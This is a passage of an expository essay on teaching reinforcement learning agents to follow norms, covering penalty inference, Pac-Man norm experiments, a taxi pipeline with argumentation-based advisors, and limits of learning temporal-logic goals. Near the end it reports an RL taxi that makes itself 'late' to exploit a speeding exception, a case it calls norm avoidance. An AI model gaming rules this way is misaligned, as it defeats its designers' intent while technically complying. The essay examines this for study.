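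In one test, the merchant's most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second most important was to avoid danger. The algorithm set a penalty of 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant went through the one dangerous area it could not avoid and took a less profitable route around the other. The more important norm had the smaller penalty because profit already gave the merchant a strong reason to reach the market. An observer who inferred these penalties from the merchant's conduct and took them as a measure of importance would rank the two norms in the wrong order.

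That computation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, for two norms on a small map. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler replaced it with a search in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026). Their program tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms, trained neural networks with each combination, and kept the one that scored best on a measure the designer chose. They tested it on Pac-Man, where the player earns points by eating food and can eat ghosts for a bonus. The table gives results for one of their two training methods.

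| Norms | Ghosts eaten per game | Games with no ghost eaten before 100 points | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | not required | 89% | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before reaching 100 points | 1.03 | 3.6% | 82% | 909 |
| The same, and skip a turn after eating one | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90% | 1,030 |

When the norms conflicted, the player usually ate one ghost in time and then left the others alone. It almost always skipped its turn afterwards. A player trained with the other method did much worse with the conflict in the third row, missing the deadline in 41 percent of games and winning only 18 percent.

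Neufeld and colleagues also gave up the strict ranking of norms. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car will never leave the garage, like the delivery robot with an infinite penalty. Their score therefore allows slightly more violations of an important norm when this leads to far fewer violations of a lesser one.

The designers supplied every norm in these experiments, along with the ranking or the score. The agents learned how to act under norms, which is a different task from finding out what the norms are.

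### The Pinocchio pipeline

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) comes closer to combining the two tasks. Its system pairs a reinforcement learner (Pinocchio) with a panel of advisors that acts as its conscience (Jiminy Cricket). Each advisor represents an interested party and contributes arguments about when a norm applies. An argument stands if every argument against it is defeated by one that stands.

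The test case is a simulated taxi on a grid of 100 squares. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are exempt while in service. The police argue that the exemption does not apply if there is a parking spot nearby. A taxi that is in service and has nowhere to park nearby may therefore stop on the road. If there is a parking spot nearby, the police argument defeats the exemption and the ban applies.

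The taxi estimates the future reward and violations for each action, then picks the most rewarding of the actions with the fewest expected violations. After two million training steps, it earned 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. It lost the other two because it couldn't detect when the morning was about to end. In a second version of the task, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points without any violations. Another version of the agent, which could tolerate one violation, took a shortcut across the pavement and earned more.

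A separate part of the pipeline extracts exceptions to a norm from records of behavior, but someone must supply the norm first. Experts also wrote the advisors' arguments for the taxi. The pipeline therefore starts with the information that an observer of conduct lacks.

### Propositions chosen in advance

Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledged that norm inference also needs someone to supply the propositions. Alcaraz points out that without meaningful symbols, Scheutz and Little's supermarket learner would mostly produce norms such as "if you visited state x, you ought to visit state y".

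Even a sensible vocabulary can fail to distinguish two actions. In the merchant's forest, Neufeld and colleagues described cutting a tree by its effect, with the merchant at a tree and then, at the next step, at a piece of wood. If wood already lies in the square next to a tree, walking from the tree to the wood fits the same description, so a merchant forbidden to cut more wood is also forbidden to take that step.

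The agent also has to perceive what the propositions describe. One set of norms allowed the Pac-Man player to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, so when it learned from images, it had to tell them apart. Both turn pale when frightened, and the player ate forbidden ghosts about twice as often as a player that received the ghosts' features directly. The program that assigned penalties still received correct labels. Neufeld and colleagues warn that errors in those labels would lead to undeserved penalties and missed violations.

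Work on rewards has gone further than work on formulas in doing without labels. The 2026 method for inferring reward machines needs none, but the groups of states it finds have no human-readable names.

### Formulas that no amount of practice can guarantee

Suppose a robot knows the right formula, G ¬collision ("never collide"), but has to learn by practice how to satisfy it. It can use either of two corridors. One is safe, and the other carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision on each trip. Over infinitely many trips, a robot that always uses the risky corridor is certain to collide, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0, compared with 1 for a robot that always uses the safe corridor.

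After a thousand trips through each corridor, the robot will most likely have had no collisions in either. A million trips might reveal the difference, but the risk could have been one in a billion. However many trips the designer allows, a risk can be too small to detect in that number and still turn certain success into certain failure.

Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2022 that this problem affects nearly all of linear temporal logic (LTL). A fixed amount of practice can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, whatever the unknown probabilities, only if a formula's truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. "No collision in the next hundred trips" meets this condition, and overlooking a one-in-a-million risk of collision on each trip would lower the chance of success by only about 0.01 percentage points. "Never collide" and "eventually repay" fail it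 because a collision or a repayment could come after any number of steps.

Discounted rewards avoid the problem because distant events hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for each collision, the expected loss in the risky corridor is about 0.0001, which a designer can ignore. Violation cost is discounted too, so a robot that minimizes it also avoids the problem, but it no longer aims to satisfy "never" literally. The theorem does not affect Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner when it is given the exact transition probabilities, but a robot among people would have to estimate them.

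### The letter and the spirit

In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that an agent sometimes has to grasp that spirit to do the right thing. They consider data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning inadequate for this and want to combine them with common-sense reasoning. Their criticism also applies to temporal logic, since a formula states only the letter of a norm.

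In the Pinocchio experiments, a taxi was forbidden to speed unless it was running late, and the system counted it as late if it had a passenger in the evening. When waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi waited until evening to pick one up so that it could speed. It did not violate the norm, but it had made itself late to use an exception meant for drivers who are late through no fault of their own.

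Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to limit it. He answers the objection that designers should simply write norms more carefully by pointing out that design flaws have often gone unnoticed in the history of computing. People can at least look for such loopholes in a readable formula before a machine finds them.

Learning the exception from conduct would not close the loophole. Suppose the demonstrators were drivers who sped only when they were late and never dawdled to give themselves an excuse. Their conduct would fit both "speed only if late" and "speed only if late through no fault of your own", and a learner biased toward short formulas would choose the first, which has the loophole.
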